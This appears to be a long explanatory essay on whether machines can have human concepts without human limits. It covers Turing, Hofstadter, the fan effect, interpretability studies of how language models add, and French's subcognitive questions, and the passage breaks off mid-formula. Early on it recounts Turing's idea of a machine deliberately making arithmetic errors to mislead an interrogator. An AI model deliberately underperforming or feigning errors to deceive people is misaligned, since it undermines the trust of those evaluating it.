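# Can an artificial mind have human concepts without human limits?

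## What it would mean to separate concepts from limits

People think with concepts, but they are also slow, forgetful, error-prone and biased. Whether a mind can have human concepts without these weaknesses is an open question in artificial intelligence, psychology and the philosophy of mind. The same mechanisms may produce both, so that a machine that grouped, compared and combined ideas as people do would also forget things and make mistakes as people do. Or the weaknesses may be specific to brains, so that an engineer could leave them out of a machine.

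An early illustration of the puzzle appears in Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing proposed a test he called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. In one of his sample questions, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column, as a tired clerk might, produces exactly this error, because the hundreds column then adds up to 16 instead of 17.

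Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but later in the paper he describes the tactic. An interrogator could identify a machine by its accuracy in arithmetic, so a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make errors chosen to mislead. A man pretending to be a machine, Turing notes, would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. In Turing's account, then, the machine only imitates limits that a person can't escape. The harder question is whether there could be a machine that also couldn't avoid being slow and making errors, and whether human concepts would be the reason.

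### Human-like concepts

A concept is a mental representation that groups things, connects to other representations and combines with them in thoughts about new cases. A mind's conceptual structure is the pattern of these relations: which things the mind treats as similar, which ideas remind it of which others, and how it interprets two ideas combined.

An imagined dialogue in Turing's paper illustrates how concepts are structured. An examiner questions a machine about its sonnet, which opens by comparing someone to a summer's day, and asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, calls Christmas to mind, that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would hardly be offended. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, and Christmas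 is a special one. Christmas belongs to the category but has little similarity to its typical members. The step from Pickwick to Christmas is association. The insult comes from combining a person with a winter's day, since neither idea is insulting alone.

People can also extend a concept to new kinds of cases. In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), a character points out that astrophysicists speak of "starquakes" on the surface of neutron stars. No definition of an earthquake written in advance would have covered a quake on a star, yet people understand the extension straight away.

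A machine's concepts are human-like to the degree that this whole pattern matches the pattern in people. Researchers can compare the two by asking both which cases are typical, what reminds them of what, and how far a word's meaning stretches. Other patterns are possible. Korteling and colleagues (2021) argue in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* that human-like intelligence is only one of many conceivable kinds. A weather computer might sort winter days by air pressure and forecast very well, yet have a "typical winter's day" that no person would recognise as typical.

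To keep the question open, we have to leave human errors out of the definition of human concepts. If "calculating" means calculating as a schoolchild does, then the program will by definition be careless and no more reliable than a store clerk, as another remark in Hofstadter's dialogue has it. Judging that two things are alike is part of conceptual structure, but mistaking one for the other is a limit. A mother of identical twins, for example, sees all day that they are alike but rarely mistakes one for the other.

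### Four kinds of limit

The human weaknesses come in at least four kinds, and a machine could have some without the rest.

Slowness is taking 30 seconds on a five-digit sum. Part of this limit is physical. Korteling and colleagues put the top speed of a nerve signal at 120 metres per second, while signals in electronics travel at nearly the speed of light. Small capacity is a limit on how much a mind can hold at once or keep over time. Most people who try to multiply two six-digit numbers in their head will lose the early partial products before they reach the later ones. Random error is a mistake like the dropped carry, which the clerk would probably not repeat on the same sum tomorrow.

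Cognitive bias is different because it repeats. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a week of news about air crashes can make flying seem more dangerous than it is. Korteling and colleagues count more than 200 such biases in the literature.

If many people estimate a quantity whose true value is *t*, each estimate can be written as *t* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is the bias they all share and *e* is random error, which varies from person to person and averages out to zero. As more people are asked, the average estimate approaches *t* + *b*. Repetition and voting therefore reduce random error but not a bias that every voter has.

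A bias also needs a norm, because the algebra defines *b* only relative to *t*. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee behaves systematically, but nobody calls it a bias, because there is no correct drink. The usual norms for judgement are logic, probability and consistent choice, but others are possible. Korteling and colleagues grant that biased reasoning often gives acceptable results in everyday situations once the time spent reasoning is considered. Resource rationality goes further and takes the best use of limited time and computation as the norm. Behaviour that is a bias under one norm can therefore be a sensible way to save time and computation under another.

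Human biases may be tied to human concepts because both may depend on association. Korteling and colleagues trace many biases to general mechanisms of the brain as a neural network, including association, which also leads people from Pickwick to Christmas. If they are right, an artificial network that associates ideas might pick up similar distortions. They nevertheless expected AI to be largely free of human biases, which is in some tension with their account. But that account is a hypothesis about how human biases arise, and it does not establish that every system that associates ideas must have them.

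### Three strengths of the claim

"You cannot have human concepts without human limits" can mean at least three things.

- In principle: no possible mind could have the concepts without the limits, whatever its size or design.
- In feasible minds: a mind with the concepts and without the limits is conceivable, but none would fit into a realistic amount of matter, energy and time.
- By present methods: no mind that engineers know how to build today has the concepts without the limits.

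The claim of principle entails the claim about feasible minds, which entails the claim about present methods, so one working counterexample built today would refute all three. The failure of every current machine would support only the claim about present methods, and a later design could overturn that claim. An exhaustive checker that never errs, but needs more storage than the available matter could provide, would refute the claim of principle but not the other two.

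The answer may also differ from one limit to the next. Slowness is the easiest to test with a thought experiment. Turing observes that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine, one that jumps between definite states. Suppose such a computer mimics a human thinker, and engineers then replace its parts with ones that run a thousand times faster. The 30-second pause shrinks to 0.03 seconds, and the concepts stay the same. Turing concedes that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, so the argument requires that a close approximation be good enough. He thought it would be, at least for the purposes of his game. If he was right, human concepts do not in principle depend on slowness. The extra speed would not improve accuracy, because the faster copy would make just as many carrying errors per sum, and a thousand times as many per hour.

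### What would count as evidence

To find out whether two abilities are separable, neuropsychologists look for one patient who has lost the first ability but kept the second, and another who shows the reverse. This pattern is called a double dissociation. A single patient is weaker evidence, because the lost ability may just be more easily disrupted by damage of any kind.

Applied to concepts and limits, the test has four cells.

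| | Slow or error-prone | Fast and accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like concepts | People | The case in dispute |
| No human-like concepts | A worn adding machine that sometimes skips a carry | A pocket calculator |

A double dissociation requires one case with human limits but no human-like concepts, and another with the concepts but not the limits. A worn adding machine is an easy example of the first, and it shows that limits alone do not produce concepts. The second is the case in dispute. People tend to cite the pocket calculator, but it has no human-like concepts, so it cannot show that such concepts survive without the limits. The same is true of any fast, accurate program that has nothing like the concept of a winter's day.

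Testing whether a system can have human concepts without human limits requires measuring both how closely its concepts match human ones and how often and in what way it fails. Even an imperfect system can provide evidence. If its errors fall by half while its judgements of similarity and typicality stay as human as before, concepts and limits are less closely tied than they seemed. If its concepts become less human every time its errors fall, that is evidence that the two are tied, at least for systems built that way.

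### What Turing said about machine error

Turing (1950) thought that people who believe machines never make mistakes are confusing two kinds of error. Errors of functioning are mechanical or electrical faults that make a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Errors of conclusion arise only when someone gives the output a meaning, for instance by reading it as an equation, and the output is false. A machine that works exactly as designed can still make errors of conclusion. It could type "0 = 1" repeatedly or, more realistically, draw general conclusions from experience, some of which will be false.

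Turing's best-known remark on the subject comes from an earlier talk to the London Mathematical Society, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, where he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was answering an objection from mathematical logic, though out of context the remark sounds like a claim that intelligence requires error in principle. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for the job must sometimes fail to answer. The objection was that a mathematician, by contrast, would keep looking for new methods until one worked. Turing replied that, in fairness, the machine should be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer, since mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we forgive them.

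A related result in the 1950 paper makes the logic easier to see. For any machine *M* that answers questions about other machines, we can build a machine *D* that contains a copy of *M*. Whenever anyone asks *D* a question, *D* first asks *M* whether *D* will ever answer "Yes" to anything. If *M* predicts that it will, *D* answers "No" to everything, and if *M* predicts that it never will, *D* answers "Yes". Any answer *M* gives about *D* is therefore wrong, and *M* can avoid the mistake only by never answering.

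So a machine that must answer every question of this kind will get some of them wrong. This result proves much less than the slogan suggests. It doesn't apply to addition, because a fixed procedure gets every sum right. A machine that may leave some questions unanswered can avoid error altogether. The proof applies even to a machine that has no concepts, so it cannot show that concepts cause mistakes. It also gives no reason to expect the mistakes to look human. Turing himself added that the theorems don't address how much intelligence a machine might display if it made no claim to infallibility.

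In a radio talk of about 1951, Turing went further and called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on entirely new methods. He supported this by observing that the most reliable people seldom find such methods. That remark is about temperament and proves little about machines. He also conflates having a risky idea with asserting it. He could have separated the two using a point he made in 1950, that the rules of logic permit a great many next steps at each stage of a proof. Choosing well among those steps makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both can be perfectly sound.

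Turing's most suggestive remark is about learning, but a probable misprint has obscured it. He wrote that a machine taught to play the imitation game needs no special coaching in human fallibility. In the printed text, this fallibility is likely to be "omitted" from the machine. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, thinks the word is a typographical error. The next sentence supports him, since there Turing says that learned processes never give complete certainty of result, because if they did nobody could unlearn them. On this reading, Turing expected machines to make both mistakes that a programmer puts in for show and mistakes that arise from learning. His reason for expecting the second kind is weak, because a habit can be open to revision and still be right every time anyone uses it. But the expectation matters more now than it did in 1950, because engineers now build the leading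 candidates for machines with human-like concepts by training them.

### Language models

Most of those candidates are language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections. Engineers train it to predict text, and usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It reads and writes in tokens, units of text such as a word or part of one. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A reasoning model is a language model with further training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The chips perform billions of multiplications and additions for every token, almost always correctly. When the text contains a wrong total, the hardware has worked correctly and the mistake is an error of conclusion.

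## Hofstadter's argument, and how language models add

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "Perhaps not". The question is one of ten speculations at the end of chapter XIX. Another is his prediction that only a generally intelligent program could beat every human player at chess, which events have thoroughly disproved, as Davis notes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. The short passage on adding gives a reason why a machine with human concepts might also have human slowness, and researchers can now check parts of that reason.

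### The argument

Hofstadter separates two levels of a mind. The lower level is the hardware, meaning neurons in a person and circuits in a computer. People think at the upper level, which he calls the symbol level, where large patterns of activity in the hardware each stand for a concept.

The levels premise is that a skill of the hardware doesn't automatically become a skill of the mind that runs on it. Neurons perform elaborate calculations, but nobody can feed the prices on a grocery bill into their neurons and read off the total. Playing on Descartes, Hofstadter writes, "I think; therefore I have no access to the level where I sum." A program whose thoughts were patterns in a vast computation would likewise be unable to use its chips directly to add the numbers it was thinking about. The chips would add without error, but they would be working on the numbers that make up its thoughts.

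Davis thinks the theme of the whole book is that a reasoner needs to move between levels, for instance by stepping back from a game to look at it from outside. That is a move up, while the argument about adding needs only the claim that a thinker can't move down into its own circuits.

The association premise concerns how a machine represents a number. A calculator stores 2 as the bits "10". Hofstadter expected a thinking machine to have a full concept of two, including the words "to" and "too", couples and deuces, the dots on a domino, the shape of the numeral and the idea of evenness. He thought this "extra baggage" would make the machine sluggish at adding. So a machine that passed the Turing test might well add as slowly as a person, and for similar reasons.

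Hofstadter's argument depends mostly on the association premise. The levels premise removes one reason to expect fast addition, but a mind with no access to its hardware could still learn to add quickly, as children learn their times tables. Only the association premise gives a reason to expect slow addition, and that reason is incomplete. Associations would slow a mind down only if it used them in every sum, and it could have many without doing so. Similarly, a large dictionary has a longer entry for "two" than a small one, but the extra length doesn't delay a reader who only wants the spelling.

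### Do associations slow people down?

The psychologist John Anderson tested something close to the association premise in *Retrieval of Propositional Information from Long-Term Memory* (1974). Participants memorised sentences that each put a person in a place, such as "The hippie is in the park". Each person and place appeared in one, two or three sentences. Participants then decided, as fast as they could, whether a sentence was one they had learned or a new pairing of a familiar person and place. Recognition took about 1.11 seconds when the person and the place each appeared in one sentence, and about 1.36 seconds when each appeared in three. Psychologists call this slowdown the fan effect, because the facts fan out from the concept.

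Anderson's explanation was that a concept has a limited supply of activation to send along its links, so each link gets less when there are more of them. In later versions of his theory, the time to recognise a sentence is roughly

*T* = *I* + *F* × (*m* × *n*)^(1/3)

where *m* is the number of facts learned about the person, *n* is the number learned about the place, and *I* is the time for reading and responding. *F* shrinks as someone practises the fact. With three facts on each side, the retrieval part of the time is the cube root of 9, or about 2.1, times as long as with one.

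Applying the formula to numbers casts doubt on the association premise. Suppose an adult knows a thousand things about two. Retrieving 2 + 3 = 5 should then take ten times as long as if that sum were the only thing they knew about two, other things being equal. Yet adults answer such sums in about a second or less. They are slower on 8 + 7, although most people surely know more about two than about eight. Practice probably explains this, since small sums come up more often, but then practice can outweigh a very large number of associations.

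Smith, Adams and Schorr (1978), in *Fact Retrieval and the Paradox of Interference*, pointed out that if every new fact slowed the retrieval of the others, experts would be the slowest to answer questions about their own subject. They had participants learn sets of facts that were either connected or unrelated. In one set, a person broke a bottle, did not delay a trip and had been chosen to christen a ship. The christening explains the other two facts. Adding a connecting fact of this kind did not slow participants down, while adding an unrelated one did.

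Reder and Anderson (1980) found a limit to this in *A Partial Resolution of the Paradox of Interference*. Well-integrated facts caused no slowdown when the false sentences in the test were unrelated to the theme, because participants could just check whether a sentence fitted the theme. When the false sentences fitted it too, participants had to pick out the exact fact, and the slowdown returned. Addition is like the harder version of the test, because many numbers near 95 are plausible answers to 36 + 59 but only one is right.

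Even so, some people combine very rich number concepts with fast calculation. The mathematician Alexander Aitken was an extraordinarily quick mental calculator, and Ian Hunter reported in *An Exceptional Talent for Calculative Thinking* (1962) that the year 1961 made him think of 37 × 53, of 44² + 5² and of 40² + 19². Aitken had far more associations with numbers than most people do, and they helped him because they were arithmetical. A single prodigy can't tell us what is normal, but his case shows that a rich concept of a number need not be slow to use.

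### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models fit the levels premise closely. GPT-J, which the volunteer group EleutherAI released in 2021, has about 6 billion adjustable numbers, so the chips running it carry out around 12 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, and it got 80.5% right. The model got about one sum in five wrong even though the chips did the underlying arithmetic almost perfectly.

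Nobody wrote an adding routine for these models, so researchers have to study their internal activity to find out how they add. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, and traced which features switched on which others.

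The computation runs along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers around 36 and around 60 switch on a feature for totals of about 92. The other path handles only the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" switches on one for "ends in 5", much as a child remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The network then combines the two results to get 95, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

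The estimate can be rough, but it has to be within about five of the true total. If it were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be ten too low. A clerk who adds 36 and 59 on paper and forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85. Two different procedures can produce the same wrong answer, which is a reason to be careful about calling a machine's mistakes human-like based on the answers alone.

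When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Hofstadter's joke about Descartes describes this well, since the process that produces the explanation seems to have no access to the process that does the sum. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so other paths may contribute.

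The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the longer paper behind Anthropic's post, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found it active when the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and the final digits 9 and 6 again give a 5. The model's associations with the journal supply the numbers to add, rather than getting in the way of the addition.

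### A clock or a bag of rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition in GPT-J and two other freely available models of similar size, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that all three represent a number as a point on a kind of helix. It has a straight line along which numbers get bigger, and four circles on which they repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. In symbols, the network's internal vector for a number *a* is approximately a fixed matrix multiplied by the list

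*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

which has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle. On the 10-step circle, 6, 36 and 96 all share one position, so that circle records the last digit.

Adding then works like turning the hand of a clock. Each step on the 10-step circle is 36 degrees, which puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the 100-step circle, each step is 3.6 degrees, so the two numbers are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

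GPT-J does this in stages across its 28 layers. Components called attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, bring both helices to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To check that the network uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal vector for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 points when they inserted the network's own vector for the right number. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices into the helix for the total.

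They suspect that the network uses circles for accuracy. A network could add along the line alone, as a slide rule does, but GPT-J's line is noisy, and a small error in length would give a wrong total. Circles work more like written digits. If this is right, the network's way of representing numbers already includes some protection against random error.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier found, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb that individual neurons apply. On 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit their rule, and the model answers 158 because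 it has the highest combined score.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers dropped by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally dropped less.

These accounts are closer than they sound. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the 2-step circle, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most important neurons in GPT-J do respond in repeating patterns, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and they accept that the clock may be only one of several methods in use. The main disagreement is about whether the parts amount to a general procedure. The error rates favour Nikankin and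 colleagues here, since a model that correctly applied column addition wouldn't get a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. But both teams used numbers short enough for the model to read as one token, and both acknowledge that a model that reads digits one at a time might add differently.

Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, the opposite of what they had suspected. But the rules promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly in the problems it got wrong. That looks more like imprecision than missing knowledge. The neurons involved hold arithmetical patterns, not associations such as dominoes and deuces.

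### Accuracy on longer numbers

A model can easily memorise some two-digit sums, so longer problems better test whether it has an exact procedure. Early general-purpose models did badly on longer problems. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and found that its accuracy on sums fell sharply between three digits and five. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found a similar drop in GPT-4's accuracy on multiplication.

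Models trained specifically for arithmetic do far better, even when they are tiny. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to add numbers of up to 20 digits. They gave each digit an extra signal marking its place in the number. The best of these networks could then add 100-digit numbers.

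Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, changed the training method instead. They trained GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, to multiply with written working, then removed the working a little at a time until the model gave the answer directly. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) lists other cases, including a tiny transformer that outperforms GPT-4 at five-digit multiplication.

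| Model | Trained on | Problem | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | General text | 3-digit sums | 80.4% | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | General text | 5-digit sums | 9.3% | Brown and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General text | Sums up to 99 + 99 | 98.0% | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| GPT-4 | General text and instructions | 3-digit × 3-digit | 59% | Dziri and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | General text and instructions | 4-digit × 4-digit | 4% | Dziri and colleagues |
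| Tiny transformer | Arithmetic | 5-digit multiplication | 99.9% | *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* |
| GPT-2 Small | Multiplication | 9-digit × 9-digit | Up to 99% | Deng and colleagues |
| Small transformer | Sums up to 20 digits | 100-digit sums | Up to 99% | McLeish and colleagues |

Reasoning models have narrowed the gap by writing out their working. Yuntian Deng tested how well several commercial models could multiply numbers of up to 20 digits each without tools. In September 2024, GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits by four, while o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, managed up to about nine by nine. Early in 2025, o3-mini reached about 13 by 13. Today's models are several generations newer and probably do better.

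A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and multiplying long numbers takes more successive steps than the model has layers. Writing out the partial products helps because it gives the model extra steps and a place to keep the results, which is also why people use paper.

### Where the errors come from

The premise that associations slow a mind down fails for ordinary language models. Such a model does essentially the same amount of computation for every token, whether the token is "2", which has many associations, such as couples and dominoes, or a string that hardly ever occurs in text. A reasoning model does take longer to multiply long numbers, but only because it writes more tokens.

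Two-digit sums offer little evidence that associations reduce accuracy, though a network that stores many of them in the same limited space could still confuse one with another. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B had 300 to 400 billion each. Llama presumably has the richest concept of two, yet it gets 2% of the sums wrong, compared with 19.5% for GPT-J and 22.8% for Pythia. If associations were the main cause of error, we would expect Llama to do worst. The comparison isn't clean, however, because Llama also saw more arithmetic and has a somewhat different design.

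A more direct test would be to take sums that a model gets wrong, suppress its non-arithmetical representations of the numbers, and see whether the answers improve. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Nikankin and colleagues, traced the mechanism mainly on problems the model had already solved, so their experiments can't show whether this would correct its mistakes.

The architecture explains some of the errors. The fixed number of layers limits how much carrying a model can do before it has to answer, and the success of McLeish and colleagues suggests that ordinary transformers lose track of each digit's position. Neither problem is inherent to neural networks, though. Engineers can fix the digit problem with a small change to the input, and models can get around the limited depth by writing out intermediate steps.

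Training seems to matter most. GPT-2 Small could not get beyond four-digit multiplication with standard training, but the same network reached nine digits when trained on Deng, Choi and Shieber's sequence of lessons. General text offers nothing like that sequence. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 training steps to 143,000 and found that rules of thumb accounted for most of its arithmetic at every stage. They saw no sign of an exact procedure taking over, and concluded that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to both training and architecture.

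The specialised networks show that a transformer can do arithmetic almost exactly, but like the pocket calculator, they have no concept of a couple or a deuce that could interfere. The comparison between GPT-J and Llama is much less controlled but more relevant, because Llama made about nine-tenths fewer errors and almost certainly knew more about numbers.

The levels premise holds up well, and the association premise is a weak explanation of how these models fail. Language models run on hardware that adds perfectly, but they had to learn addition as a separate skill, and most learned it imperfectly from examples that were never meant to teach it.

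### Hofstadter in 2023

Hofstadter has since changed his mind about machines, although his later remarks are more about thinking in general than about arithmetic. Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, reports in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) that by 2014 he feared the mind might turn out to be a "bag of tricks". In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that the human mind was perhaps less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and that he had been wrong to think machines were very far from rivalling it.

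Hofstadter was surprised that language models are feed-forward, meaning signals pass through the layers in one direction only. He had never expected deep thinking to come out of such a network. Their only loop, which feeds each written token back into the input, is much simpler than the tangled loops he had described in the book.

A few weeks later he told David Brooks, for the *New York Times* column *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed* (2023), that AI programs could now find the essence of a situation, which he regards as the heart of intelligence. Brooks's example is recognising sour grapes when someone dismisses a thing they couldn't have. Hofstadter asked how we can say programs aren't thinking if they can do this.

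By that standard, his 1979 speculation described the machines of 2023 rather well. GPT-4 could recognise sour grapes, and it got 96% of four-digit multiplications wrong. But its extra baggage probably didn't cause these errors.

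## Learning human-like concepts with and without human limits

People acquire the associations that Hofstadter called extra baggage through experience, as a child learns what dominoes are by playing with them. A language model gets its associations from text. It has no body or childhood, and it has an exact memory of the text in its context window. If human concepts can develop only through a human life, a language model can't have them, however few errors it makes.

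### French's test of unconscious associations

Robert French, who had worked with Hofstadter on computer models of analogy, argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass Turing's imitation game. An interrogator could expose anything else by asking what French called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations between concepts.

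One version uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster when they have just read "bread" than when they have just read "dog". An interrogator could measure many such differences in a group of volunteers, then give both candidates the same task and pick as the human the one whose times are closer to the group's average. French thought a machine would always fail, because nobody could work out in advance how strongly each human concept activates every other.

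His rating games look more innocent. People judge how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear. Nobody has seen these words before, but most English speakers would agree that "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal and "Flugly" is a rather sweet one for a bear. According to French, "Flugly" activates "ugly" but also "snugly" and "cuddly", and for a teddy bear the pleasant associations outweigh the unpleasant one. People also rate one everyday thing as another, such as grand pianos as wheelbarrows or dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but French would give them about 4 out of 10 because children hide in piles of them.

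The body matters as well. French imagines someone exactly like us except that their eyes are on their knees. This person would experience cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers differently, and enough questions about such things would reveal the difference.

French's argument rules out human concepts without a human life, but it allows for machines that are intelligent and very capable, with concepts of their own. In his parable, islanders who have seen no flying animals except seagulls devise a test of flight that only a seagull can pass, so a helicopter fails it. He thought that every intelligent being needs some network of overlapping associations, which is what lets a starving person see shoes as food, but he saw no reason why the network should be the same as ours.

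A human life is different from human limits, though. A being with a human body, a human childhood and a flawless memory might do well on the rating games. It might fail the reaction-time test if it recognised every word at the same speed, but that would only show that its timing isn't human. "Bread" could still be closer to "butter" than to "dog" in its conceptual structure.

### Turney's reply

Peter Turney thought a machine could get the associations second-hand. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), he used AltaVista, a search engine that then covered about 350 million web pages, to measure how strongly two words go together:

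score = (pages where the two words occur within ten words of each other) / (pages with the second word)

A refined version of this score gave the right answer to 74% of 80 synonym questions from an English test for foreign students. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%.

Turney then tried questions that French had used in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), a restatement of the argument. Since Flugly is an invented name, he searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu". For the name questions, he counted only pages that also contained a context word such as "teddy". He settled on each search, and the rule for converting scores to ratings from 1 to 10, before he saw any results.

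| Question | Matching pages | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flugly for a glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 1 |
| Flugly for an accountant in a comic film | 4 of 21,682 | 2 |
| Flugly for a teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 10 |
| Banana peels as musical instruments | 1 of 2,998 | 1 |
| Radios as musical instruments | 1,253 of 1,006,207 | 4 |
| Coconut shells as musical instruments | 5 of 1,880 | 10 |

French had ranked the three uses of Flugly in the same order, and Turney reports that French seemed to agree the answers were human-like. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Turney's rule gives the lowest score in each group a 1 and the highest a 10, so only the order and the middle rating could have been wrong. The only match for the actress was a page about a milk advertising campaign, where "actress" appeared near "Fluid". He also compared the ratings with human opinion only through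 an informal survey.

Still, the teddy bear probably got its 10 for much the same reason French gave. "Fluffy" presumably accounts for most of the 421 matches, and French had listed it among the words that "Flugly" calls to mind. People's writing reflects their associations, so a machine can collect those associations without having the experiences that produced them.

French later moved some way towards this view. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he describes a small finger experiment that anyone with hands can try but a computer can't. He concedes that somebody has probably written about the result online. He also suggests that a full record of everything a person has seen, heard and read might allow a machine to build a network of associations similar enough to a person's to pass the Turing test.

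Text even contains much information about the senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT models to judge how similar pairs of sensory stimuli are. The models' answers correlated with human judgements in all six datasets. They also reproduced the colour wheel, on which violet is next to red, and the pitch spiral, on which notes an octave apart are close together.

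### Knowing about a limit and having it

Some concepts seem harder to learn without human limits because they are about those limits. People would hardly have the concepts of boredom and effort if their attention never flagged and they never found anything difficult. One might argue that a mind without such limits can't really understand boredom or effort, in which case at least a few human concepts would depend on human weaknesses.

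But knowing about a limit is different from having it. A doctor who has never had a migraine can tell one from other headaches, predict what will trigger it and understand why the patient has closed the curtains. People learn many concepts indirectly. Ciaccio and Rinaldi note in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025) that a person can acquire a concept from language alone as well as by seeing, tasting or grasping something. A machine could predict that a clerk will make more mistakes in the tenth hour of adding than in the first, and that a break will help, without its own adding getting worse. If having a concept means grouping cases as people do, connecting them with other ideas and applying them to new situations, the machine could have the concept of effort.

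The machine might still lack the feeling of effort. If that feeling is part of the concept, which is a defensible view, then the machine understands effort only partly. But this objection applies only to a small family of concepts, which doesn't include winter's days or dominoes. Even knowing the feeling may not require a lasting limit, since people who have recovered from insomnia still know what exhaustion is like.

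### How closely models' concepts match human ones

Psychologists often measure conceptual structure by presenting three things and asking which is least like the other two. The answer depends on context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which go together as food when the third object is a table. When the third object is wine, milk may go with the wine, leaving tomato as the odd one out.

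The THINGS dataset applies this task to photographs of 1,854 objects, which form about a billion possible triplets. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that 12,340 people made 4.7 million judgements. Du, Fu and colleagues collected another 4.7 million judgements on the same objects from AI models for *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024). *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images.

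For each model, the researchers described every object with 66 numbers, none of them negative, and adjusted the numbers until they predicted the model's choices. In this method, the similarity *s* of two objects is what you get by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The predicted probability that *k* is the odd one out among *i*, *j* and *k* is

*P*(*k*) = exp(*s*_ij) / [exp(*s*_ij) + exp(*s*_ik) + exp(*s*_jk)]

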